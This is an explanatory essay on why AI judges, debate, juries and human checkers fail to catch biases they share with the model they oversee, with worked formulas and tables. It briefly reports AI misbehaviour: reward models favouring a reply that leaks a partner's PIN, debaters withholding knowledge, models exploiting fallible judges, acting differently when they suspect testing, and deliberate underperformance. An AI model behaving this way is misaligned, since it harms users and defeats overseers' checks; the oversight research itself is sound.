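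Transluce published the plan in July 2026 as a proposal, with a series of smaller trials to test whether it works. If it does, it could reduce dependence on the list of concepts one model happens to propose. Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running a program always shows its true output, but a program can still measure the wrong thing. If it uses an AI judge to rate the answers, and the judge scores "professional" writing higher, rerunning the program will only reproduce that bias.

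## When the overseer shares the model's bias

A company that distrusts its AI judge can ask a second model to check the verdicts, but this helps only if the two models miss different things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two overseers make the same mistake. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of biased outputs that the two judges miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

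p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each judge misses 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Biased outputs that both miss | Share of the first judge's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 0% |

Each judge catches 80% of biased outputs in every row, so testing the judges separately would not show which row applies. Their agreement would not show it either, because two judges who approve an output may both be right or both have missed the same bias.

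### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models in pairs, using questions that both models had answered wrongly. The two often chose the same wrong answer, and did so more often if they came from the same developer, used the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them.

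*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models make similar errors partly because developers train them on much of the same internet text, refine them with similar human feedback, and build them on the same basic design. In the paper's experiment, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures exaggerate how alike the models are, because each error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome was the same for every model. If one forecaster gave every event a 40% chance and another gave every event a 60% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated even if they shared no reasoning.

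Human ratings are a likely way for social bias to enter models. Mire and colleagues note that raters often do not represent a model's users, and that developers disclose little about who the raters are. They also cite research in which tweets in African American Language were more likely to be labeled "offensive". If a prejudice is common in the population from which two developers recruit, they could hire entirely different raters and still train that prejudice into both models.

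### Higher marks for similar models

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of similarity called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It uses multiple-choice questions, on which a model gives each option a probability. For each question, the researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for every option and add up the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, A. They then work out E, the agreement they would expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. The measure is

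CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E).

This measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but here 0 means that the models are no more alike than expected from their accuracy.

For example, take two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right and are certain of every answer. If they were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, and a third of those shared failures would fall on the same wrong option. So

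E = 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653.

If the two models in fact agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is

(0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42.

CAPA counts two models as similar only if they are wrong in the same way, while older measures could count them as similar just because both were wrong.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once as free response. They calculated CAPA scores from the multiple-choice answers, and nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

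Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Part of this reflects real quality, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was still statistically significant for all nine judges.

The judge had only its own knowledge to go on, so it would tend to mark answers correct when they contained mistakes it would also make. This could produce this result even if the judge neither recognised nor favoured a related model's style.

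The researchers also tested whether models make more similar mistakes as they improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes were more alike even after adjusting for accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. All the models date from before February 2025, and the experiments used only multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they do not show whether social biases have also become more alike.

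Similarity also seems to matter when one model trains another. In 12 pairings of a small model with a larger one, the larger model learned more from the smaller one's labels on tasks where the two had differed more at the start. The difference in their accuracy explained some of this, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers accounted for it. A judge that resembles the model it oversees may therefore be less useful for training it, as well as find fewer problems in its output.

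### A judge's own writing and character

A judge has the most in common with the model it evaluates when the two are the same model. If a model prefers its own answer, however, the answer may simply be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out that explanation by comparing only answers of about equal quality.

Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. Its self-preference was the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus the share in which it consistently chose a designated answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat,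 from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score:

0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference score, at −0.229, so it usually preferred other models' answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed almost no preference. A company therefore cannot assume that a model will be lenient towards its own work, and excluding the overseen model from the judging could remove an unusually strict judge.

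Six of the 13 models that were best at picking the clearly better of two answers also favoured their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models than in smaller ones, but it compared only models from one family, Qwen2.5. Size may reduce the bias within a family, but capable models from different developers may still differ in how biased they are.

The weak point in Yang and colleagues' method is its definition of equal quality. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrated Claude's answers, Claude could have been right to prefer the alternatives, and the method would still count this as bias. The paper's figures for Qwen3-235B-Thinking are also hard to reconcile, because the model scored 0.12 overall but at least 0.34 on each of three task types that together made up 86% of the requests.

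Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by asking judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority choice. The bias fell by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly preferred their own answers. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction in the other three must have been below 20%. A prejudice about dialect could easily affect the choices on both clarity and logic, and this method would then leave it in place.

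Developers also train models to have a particular character, meaning a set of values and dispositions. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family.

Garg ran the test because of a dilemma in choosing an overseer. Earlier experiments had found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, so a closely related model might be the best-informed monitor, but it might also share the overseen model's blind spots. In Garg's test, belonging to the same model family as a story's author did not help a judge recognise the author's character. On that task, at least, a related judge would have given a company no extra insight to offset the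 risk of shared values.

### How much a second debater can add

If two models know the same things, a debate between them should reveal little that either could not have provided alone. Young (2026) formalizes this intuition as a theorem in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*.

Young represents each possible answer as a point in a space with many dimensions. A scoring rule, such as a set of written principles, is a direction in that space, and an answer scores higher the further it extends in that direction. Each model's training gives it access to only some dimensions. Let K be the best score that the better model can reach alone, and let η measure what the other model can add in dimensions that the first cannot reach. These two contributions are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the best score they can reach together, √(K² + η²). The gain from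 debate is therefore

√(K² + η²) − K.

If the better model scores 0.8 alone, the gains are as follows.

| What the other model adds (η) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 |

Scores in this model cannot exceed 1, so 0.6 is the most the other debater could add. Raising that addition from 0.1 to 0.6 makes the gain about 32 times larger, so a slightly different debater is hardly worth adding. Extra debaters also bring diminishing returns. After a second model has added 0.3, a third that adds another 0.3 raises the score by 0.051 instead of 0.054.

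Young assumes that two models with the same training data have access to the same dimensions, so η is 0 and debate does no better than ordinary AI feedback. In Kenton's experiment, however, debate did better than AI feedback even though one model played both sides. The theorem assumes a judge that applies the scoring rule perfectly, but much of the benefit in Kenton's experiment came from stopping the model from exploiting a fallible judge. Debate between copies of one model can therefore help catch that kind of cheating, even if the copies add no new knowledge.

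The theorem also assumes that the scoring rule is linear, so that strengths and weaknesses add up. Many real rules are not linear; for example, a reply containing an ethnic slur should fail however helpful the rest of it is. Young regards the linearity assumption as most reasonable when comparing answers that differ only slightly. The theorem further assumes that both debaters play as well as possible, so the formula gives an upper limit on what debate would achieve. Young shows separately that when an answer needs knowledge from both debaters, too large a reward for winning can lead them to withhold what they know.

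Prejudice in the scoring rule would remain even if η were large. If a second debater helped find the applicant who best satisfies a prejudiced rule, this would count as a gain under the formula.

### Social bias in judges and reward models

Most research on shared errors uses questions with answer keys. Direct evidence of social bias comes from comparing how models score the same content in different dialects. All 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were less accurate on African American Language, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

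Some of the resulting errors affected safety. One reward model preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that revealed the PIN when the researchers translated the exchange into African American Language. The reward models also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language. A developer who trained a chatbot with such a reward model could teach it to do the same, and a judge built from similar ratings would not flag the problem.

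On texts written by people, only six of the models favoured mainstream English, while nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. Unlike in normal use, these texts came without a user request, so neither set of results establishes how the models treat real conversations.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Both versions of each problem came with the same correct answer, so a reward model that judged only content would give them the same score. Eight of the ten models showed a significant difference. The table gives the average difference across all ten, where a positive figure means the standard version scored higher.

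| Type of problem | Standard version minus African American version |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Every model's preference changed direction with the topic, so an auditor who checked a judge only on logic problems could reach the wrong conclusion about how it scores algorithm problems. In one model family, further training reversed the average preference.

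These differences may have a limited effect on training, because a reward model usually compares several answers to the same question, and here only the question's dialect varied. They matter more for a judge that scores people's own writing, as the hiring company's does.

Yang also found a disadvantage that begins before developers collect any human ratings. Nine models from three families, tested when they had only learned to continue text, were all worse at predicting text in African American Vernacular English than in standard English. Finished models were about 3 percentage points less accurate on reasoning questions in the dialect, while random misspellings in standard English lowered their accuracy by about 1 point or less. Difficulty with a dialect is not the same as prejudice against its speakers. But since all three families had this difficulty, choosing a judge from another developer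 would probably not avoid the problem.

Models can also share a bias against groups that auditors seldom think to protect. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 descriptions of personal conflicts. Researchers in China gave ten models, including GPT-5.4, paired versions that differed only in gender-related details. The models blamed men more than women for the same misconduct and showed men less empathy. Researchers have since investigated how much of this difference comes from harshness towards men and how much from protectiveness towards the women affected.

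### Judges from different developers

Pairing a judge with one from another company may not stop both from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether a claim is true. When the two models came from different families rather than the same one, the average correlation between their probes' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

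The formula for joint misses shows why the benefit is so small. If two judges each miss 20% of biased outputs, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing the second judge with one that misses only 10% would reduce it to 6.3%. A company should therefore care more about a judge's accuracy than about who made it. However, measuring accuracy requires an agreed set of correct verdicts, which doesn't exist for a disputed standard of writing.

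Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They gave each model pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. Two overseers are therefore wrong together on at least the share of pairs where each accepts both claims.

The hiring company could ask two judges whether Ana's application is stronger than Beth's, and separately whether Beth's is stronger than Ana's. Judges that said yes to both would be inconsistent, and therefore unreliable. But judges with a firm prejudice against Beth's way of writing would say yes to the first question and no to the second, just as they would if Ana really were the stronger candidate. The check would therefore miss a prejudice that the judges applied consistently.

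Using probes to read the overseers' internal activity, instead of relying on their written verdicts, reduced the share of false claims that both overseers accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, with the number of accepted claims held equal. This was only because the probes were more accurate; they did not make the overseers more independent. The researchers also trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two overseers had accepted. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only about 65% of the time on new ones, where guessing would achieve 50%. Training it also required labelled examples, which a company would not have for a prejudice that nobody had yet recognised.

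### Juries

A larger panel can cancel out scattered mistakes. As Gorbett and colleagues report, though, a 2026 study by Kohli found that nine leading AI judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, the usual formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges whose votes have a correlation of about 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

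A correlation of that size could arise from a single shared blind spot. Suppose each judge misses 20% of biased outputs, and half of those misses involve a prejudice that all the judges hold, while the other half are independent. The table compares majority verdicts from these judges with those from fully independent ones.

| Judges on the panel | Biased outputs missed, independent judges | Biased outputs missed, judges with a shared blind spot |
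|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

The larger panel removes nearly all the scattered mistakes, but it still misses the 10% of biased outputs that no member can recognise. Its verdicts would also look more trustworthy, because the judges would all agree on those outputs.

Acting on a flag from any one judge, instead of waiting for a majority, would not help with the shared blind spot either, because no judge would flag the biased output. It would also raise more false alarms. If three independent judges each wrongly flag 5% of harmless outputs, about 14% of harmless outputs will get at least one flag.

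Mixing models can make a panel more useful, and may have done so in Carro's experiment, where discussion improved mixed panels. The improvement depends on at least one member that can detect what the others miss. A company could look for such members by testing candidates on the same text in two dialects and choosing judges that lean in opposite directions. Among Mire's reward models, the strongest preferences on human-written texts were 0.65 standard deviations for African American Language and 0.34 for mainstream English. Averaging two such judges might offset much of the bias in that test, but Yang's results suggest that the balance could change with the topic.

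### Scoring overseers against one another

When nobody knows the right verdict, developers can reward judges based on other judges' reports. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a well-known version, the peer-prediction method that Miller and colleagues published in 2005. It rewards a judge for how well its report predicts another randomly chosen judge's report. Under certain assumptions about the judges' prior beliefs, a judge does best by reporting honestly if the others do too.

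Honesty is only one of the stable outcomes. If every judge always answers "fair", each answer predicts the others perfectly, and no judge gains by looking more closely. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that uninformative arrangements like this can reward judges at least as much as honest ones. The method also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy. Judges that regard informal writing as a sign of poor work can report that view honestly, predict one another well and receive their full reward.

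*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a more general theory for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a designer can make rewards for AI as large as they like, since the rewards need not cost money. Each agent reports on itself, and the mechanism scores its predictions about the other agents to make honesty worthwhile. If the agents hold distinct beliefs about one another, the designer can bring about any outcome the agents can produce. The researchers present this as a theoretical benchmark and acknowledge that current AI agents may not have such elaborate beliefs. Copies of one model, or models trained very similarly, may also lack distinct beliefs. And a designer who shares the agents' prejudice could use the mechanism to bring about a prejudiced outcome.

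*EigenBench* (2025) has models judge how well one another's behaviour fits a written set of values. It gives more weight to the verdicts of models that score well, on the premise that a model whose behaviour fits the values is also a better judge of others. That premise may hold for many values, but if most of the models share a prejudice, they can mark down a model that dissents and so reduce its influence.

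In a simplified version with three judges, each divides its trust between the other two. Judges A and B share a prejudice, so each gives the other 80% of its trust and gives C, the dissenter, 20%. C divides its trust equally between A and B. If each judge's weight is the trust it receives, multiplied by the weight of whoever gives it, then C's weight c satisfies

c = 0.2(1 − c),

which gives c ≈ 0.17. With equal votes, C would have had a third of the total weight. The system has halved the influence of the only judge that could have detected the bias.

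## Checking a finding when the human checkers share the bias

An AI judge that detects a prejudice the other judges share can lose influence for disagreeing with them, and the same can happen when people check its work. Developers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, so if it flags a bias that those people miss, the flag counts as an error.

Suppose the hiring company's reviewers and three AI judges each look for bias in the same ten rejections. Two contain an ethnic insult. Two more penalise an applicant for informal writing, which we assume has no bearing on the job, so these are biased too. The other six are fair. The reviewers all think applicants should write "professionally", so they flag only the two rejections with insults.

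| | People | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 2 insults | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Flags among the 2 writing penalties | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Flags among the 6 fair rejections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased rejections caught | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Agreement with people | – | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Judge B makes no mistakes but has the lowest agreement, below even Judge C, which overlooks an open insult. The order is the same by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for A, 0.62 for C and 0.55 for B.

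We know that judge B is right only because we set up the example that way. To the company, B's two extra flags would look like false alarms. Asking the reviewers to recheck those cases would help if they had been careless, but reviewers who believe in the standard would probably reject the flags again.

This kind of check relies on what *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) calls convergent validity. A new measure has it if its results correlate with those of an already validated measure. The paper, a position paper with no new experiments, objects that the human ratings may not have been validated. Researchers often give human raters vague definitions or none, and then give AI judges different ones. Three studies tested AI judges on fluency using the same set of rated summaries, but one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another wrote its own.

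The objection is stronger for contested concepts such as hate speech, where people's reasons for disagreeing may be worth knowing. AI judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, so replacing people with them can make a dispute look settled. Kumar's and Hida's teams reported high agreement between their AI judges and people, but the two could still share a bias.

Developers may even select for a shared bias. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) says that people who use AI judges typically try out different models and instructions, then report how well the final version correlates with a reference. If the hiring company chose the judge that agreed most with its reviewers, it would pick A. If it adjusted B's instructions to raise agreement, it would teach B to ignore the writing penalties.

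There is some direct evidence that people let a bias pass because they share it. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, genders and political views facing everyday choices, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. They collected 506 situations in which the groups chose differently, then showed 500 Americans pairs of these cases and asked which deserved a review for bias.

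In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that the AI had made women overly fearful, but another thought the behaviour was realistic. The instructions had said that an AI system playing a role made the choices, yet participants often treated them as facts about real groups. This finding comes from 451 written explanations by 88 people, which show that the reaction occurs but not how common it is in the population.

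### Whether a gap exists and whether it is unfair

A checker's beliefs about women don't change the count of who used the siren, but the count alone doesn't show whether the pattern is fair. The participant who found the siren realistic could accept the figures and still see nothing wrong.

Alexander and colleagues could replace a situation up to three times if it produced no significant difference, and they did not correct their statistics for the extra attempts. If the groups never differed, four attempts at the 5% level would still produce a false finding for about 19% of the 804 combinations of activity and social attribute they tested, or roughly 150. They found far more differences than that, so most are probably real, but dozens may be due to chance.

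The result also depends on what an auditor counts. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of gender bias about occupations on the same ten models. Eight found bias, but two widely cited ones found almost none because the models usually answered "unknown" or "equal". A company that used only those two could have concluded that its model was fair.

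The direction of the bias also varied between tests. Models mostly favoured women when choosing between equal candidates, but tended to follow traditional male stereotypes when writing freely or working out whom a pronoun referred to. Agreement between the tests on which models were more biased was 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), where chance alone would give about 0.12. The study could have missed weak agreement, since this comparison covered only nine models and each test had only 12 to 40 questions. But its results suggest that an auditor can establish a gap on one task without learning much about others.

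Once people agree on a count, they still need a standard. The American government's four-fifths rule, one of the established audit measures that Alexander and colleagues mention, treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. The hiring company's rates of 46% and 50% give a ratio of

46 / 50 = 0.92,

which passes, although the gap is real.

Reasonable standards can also conflict. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) discusses data on American defendants from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In these data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people in each group who will be rearrested, and half of its flags in each group are correct.

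| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 210 | 120 |
| Correctly flagged | 126 | 72 |
| Wrongly flagged | 126 | 72 |
| Not rearrested | 790 | 880 |
| Share of those not rearrested whom the tool flagged | 16% | 8% |

A flag is equally reliable for both groups, but a Black defendant who is not rearrested is twice as likely to receive one. As long as the groups' rearrest rates differ, a tool that makes mistakes cannot give both groups the same flag reliability, the same share of rearrests caught and the same share of people wrongly flagged, so somebody has to decide which of these matters most.

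Asking people to judge a finding reintroduces their assumptions. Tong and colleagues surveyed 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate, and a model trained only on patients of Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that stayed at 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

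When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal results. When the models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference, even though the first option would have been better for one race and no worse for the other. The system's lead over the first option was statistically weak. The preference also became unclear when the race with less accurate results had less training data, which suggests that people accept a gap more readily when they don't blame it on poor data.

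Some participants may have favored the system that seemed most plausible rather than the fairest one. Most were familiar with machine learning, and the researchers kept only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey, mainly because many did not finish or answered inconsistently. Still, the result suggests how a shared bias could affect which standard reviewers choose. Reviewers who already believe that one group writes badly may use that belief to explain a hiring gap, and so judge the gap fair.

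### Grading by experts

An overseer's accuracy is easier to test if the right answers do not come from people who share the bias. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, proposed one such test, called sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the results only at the end. If a method works repeatedly, people might trust it on questions that no expert can grade.

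Anthropic's 2022 experiment with an unreliable assistant was a simplified version of this procedure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the experiment's two tests.

| | Exam questions | Questions about long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

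People working with the model closed a little over half of the gap between their own accuracy and the experts'. They were also overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined vote showed maximum confidence, they were right 81% of the time.

The experiment used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could show them in real use. The results for each test come from only four people, because Anthropic left out a fifth participant who did better without help than the model did. Recchia's reanalysis suggests that many participants accepted the model's answer when they did not know the answer themselves.

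A version for social bias might ask ordinary reviewers to assess rejections with a model's help, then have linguists who study dialect grade their conclusions. This would keep the reviewers' prejudice out of the grades, but not the linguists'. The company might instead choose its most experienced recruiters as the experts, and they may be the people who set the standard for "professional" writing.

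The company could do part of the grading without experts. It could run a paired test of writing style on thousands of applications, keep the results secret, and ask reviewers to work out from a smaller sample whether style affects the decisions. It could then use the secret results to grade their answers, though not their opinions about whether the effect was fair.

### Planting a bias on purpose

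Researchers can also give a model a known bias and see whether an overseer finds it. For example, they might instruct or train a hiring model to reject more applicants who write informally, then mix it with unaltered models and ask the overseer which ones penalise informal writing. The researchers know which model they altered, so they can measure how often the overseer finds the bias and how often it raises false alarms.

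Arcuschin's team checked its pipeline by planting hidden biases, and the pipeline caught 85% of them. With only 40 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%. In Wilson's hiring experiment, the AI recommendations contained a planted bias, and most participants followed them.

Researchers can also test for bias by changing a detail that should not affect the judgment. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), AI agents graded a file of answers that were all written by one model but labelled as the work of different models. Every agent tested gave higher marks to answers labelled with the name of a more capable model. An instruction to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers could detect the bias by comparing marks under different labels, so no person had to judge which answers were better. The same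 design would work with the names of social groups.

A planted bias may be easier to find than a real one because a model may apply an explicit instruction consistently, while a bias learned from data may be weak and appear only with certain jobs or topics. METR had a similar problem with the deliberate underperformance it created, much of which it considered obvious. Auditors who catch 85% of planted biases could therefore catch a much smaller share of real ones.

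Researchers will also plant only the biases that occur to them, but they do not have to disapprove of a bias to plant it. Reviewers who believe in "professional" writing could build a model that penalises informal writing and check whether their AI judge reports the penalty. They would then know whether the judge could detect it, even if they still considered the penalty fair.

### Reviewers from the affected group

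People who belong to the group a bias harms, or who know that group well, may notice bias that others miss. To use them as a check, a company would recruit enough reviewers from the group, have them assess outputs before they see anyone else's verdicts, and report their answers separately.

*LLJ Cards* cites two studies that support this approach. Patton and colleagues found that annotators familiar with gang-related activity and those unfamiliar with it disagreed strongly about texts from marginalised communities. Fleisig and colleagues found that annotators' demographic background can influence what they label as hate speech. Both studies show that a company can change the reference answers by choosing different annotators, though neither establishes which annotators were right.

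An ordinary majority vote would waste much of this knowledge. Suppose reviewers judge independently, and those from the affected group notice a certain bias 70% of the time while others notice it 20% of the time. The table shows how often at least three members of a five-person panel would flag it.

| Reviewers from the affected group | Chance that the panel flags the bias |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 6% |
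| 1 of 5 | 13% |
| 5 of 5 | 84% |

Adding one informed reviewer barely changes the panel's verdict, although that reviewer alone would notice the bias 70% of the time. If the company then used the panel's verdicts to validate an AI judge, a judge that noticed the bias would usually appear wrong. Reporting each group of reviewers' results separately would show the disagreement.

Some members of a group may accept a standard that puts them at a disadvantage. An applicant who worked hard to learn "professional" English might defend that standard more firmly than anyone. People may also be less alert to harm to other groups. In the Penn State research, for example, Black participants often noticed a problem only when the unhappy faces were Black. A company would therefore need reviewers from several groups, including some it had not thought of as disadvantaged, and would still have to decide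 what to do when they disagreed.

### Later outcomes

Recent models often suspect they are being tested, which also weakens experiments with planted cues or test questions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. A model that treats groups equally in a test may therefore not do so in real use.

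Wording that resembles a test can also change the result, whether or not a model detects that it is being tested. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six older models to choose pronouns for people with features such as long hair or a moustache. When prompts were phrased as test questions or mentioned gender, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Some of this is unsurprising, since asking for a "gendered pronoun" differs from asking for any word.

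Records of what later happened to people avoid the problem of human checkers sharing the bias. A bank can compare its model's decisions with who repaid their loans, and an employer can compare its model's decisions with how well people did the job. An auditor can test whether a bank holds one group to a higher standard by comparing borrowers from each group who only just qualified. If those from one group repay more often, the bank has probably been demanding more of them.

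Comparing the average repayment rates of all borrowers in each group can give the wrong answer. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In group A, half the borrowers have a 95% chance and half have an 81% chance, so 88% repay. In group B, a quarter have a 95% chance and the rest have an 81% chance, so 84.5% repay. The bank applied the same rule to everyone, but the averages make it look more lenient with group B.

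Averages can also hide discrimination. If the bank had required an 85% chance of repaying from group B, and every borrower it approved there had an 88% chance, then 88% would have repaid in both groups. Comparing the borrowers who only just qualified would reveal the difference, since 81% of them would have repaid in group A and 88% in group B. Researchers call this infra-marginality. Tong and colleagues use the term for the wider problem that groups can have different results under the same rule because their circumstances differ.

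The recorded outcome may itself be biased. The COMPAS figures count arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the defendants. If 30% of both groups had reoffended, and the police had caught 70% of the Black reoffenders but only 40% of the white ones, the rearrest rates would be

0.30 × 0.70 = 21% and 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%,

exactly the rates in the data. The figures are therefore consistent with equal reoffending and unequal policing, and also with equal policing and unequal reoffending. An AI system that predicted rearrest perfectly could still reproduce a bias in who gets arrested. Loan repayment is a more objective outcome, but it too can reflect earlier discrimination, for instance if one group pays higher interest and so finds it harder to repay.

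Outcomes are also missing for the people a system rejects. A bank does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, and the hiring company does not learn how well the informal writers would have worked. The company could find out by hiring a random sample of the otherwise qualified applicants its writing standard would exclude, then comparing how many customer problems they solve with how many other employees solve.
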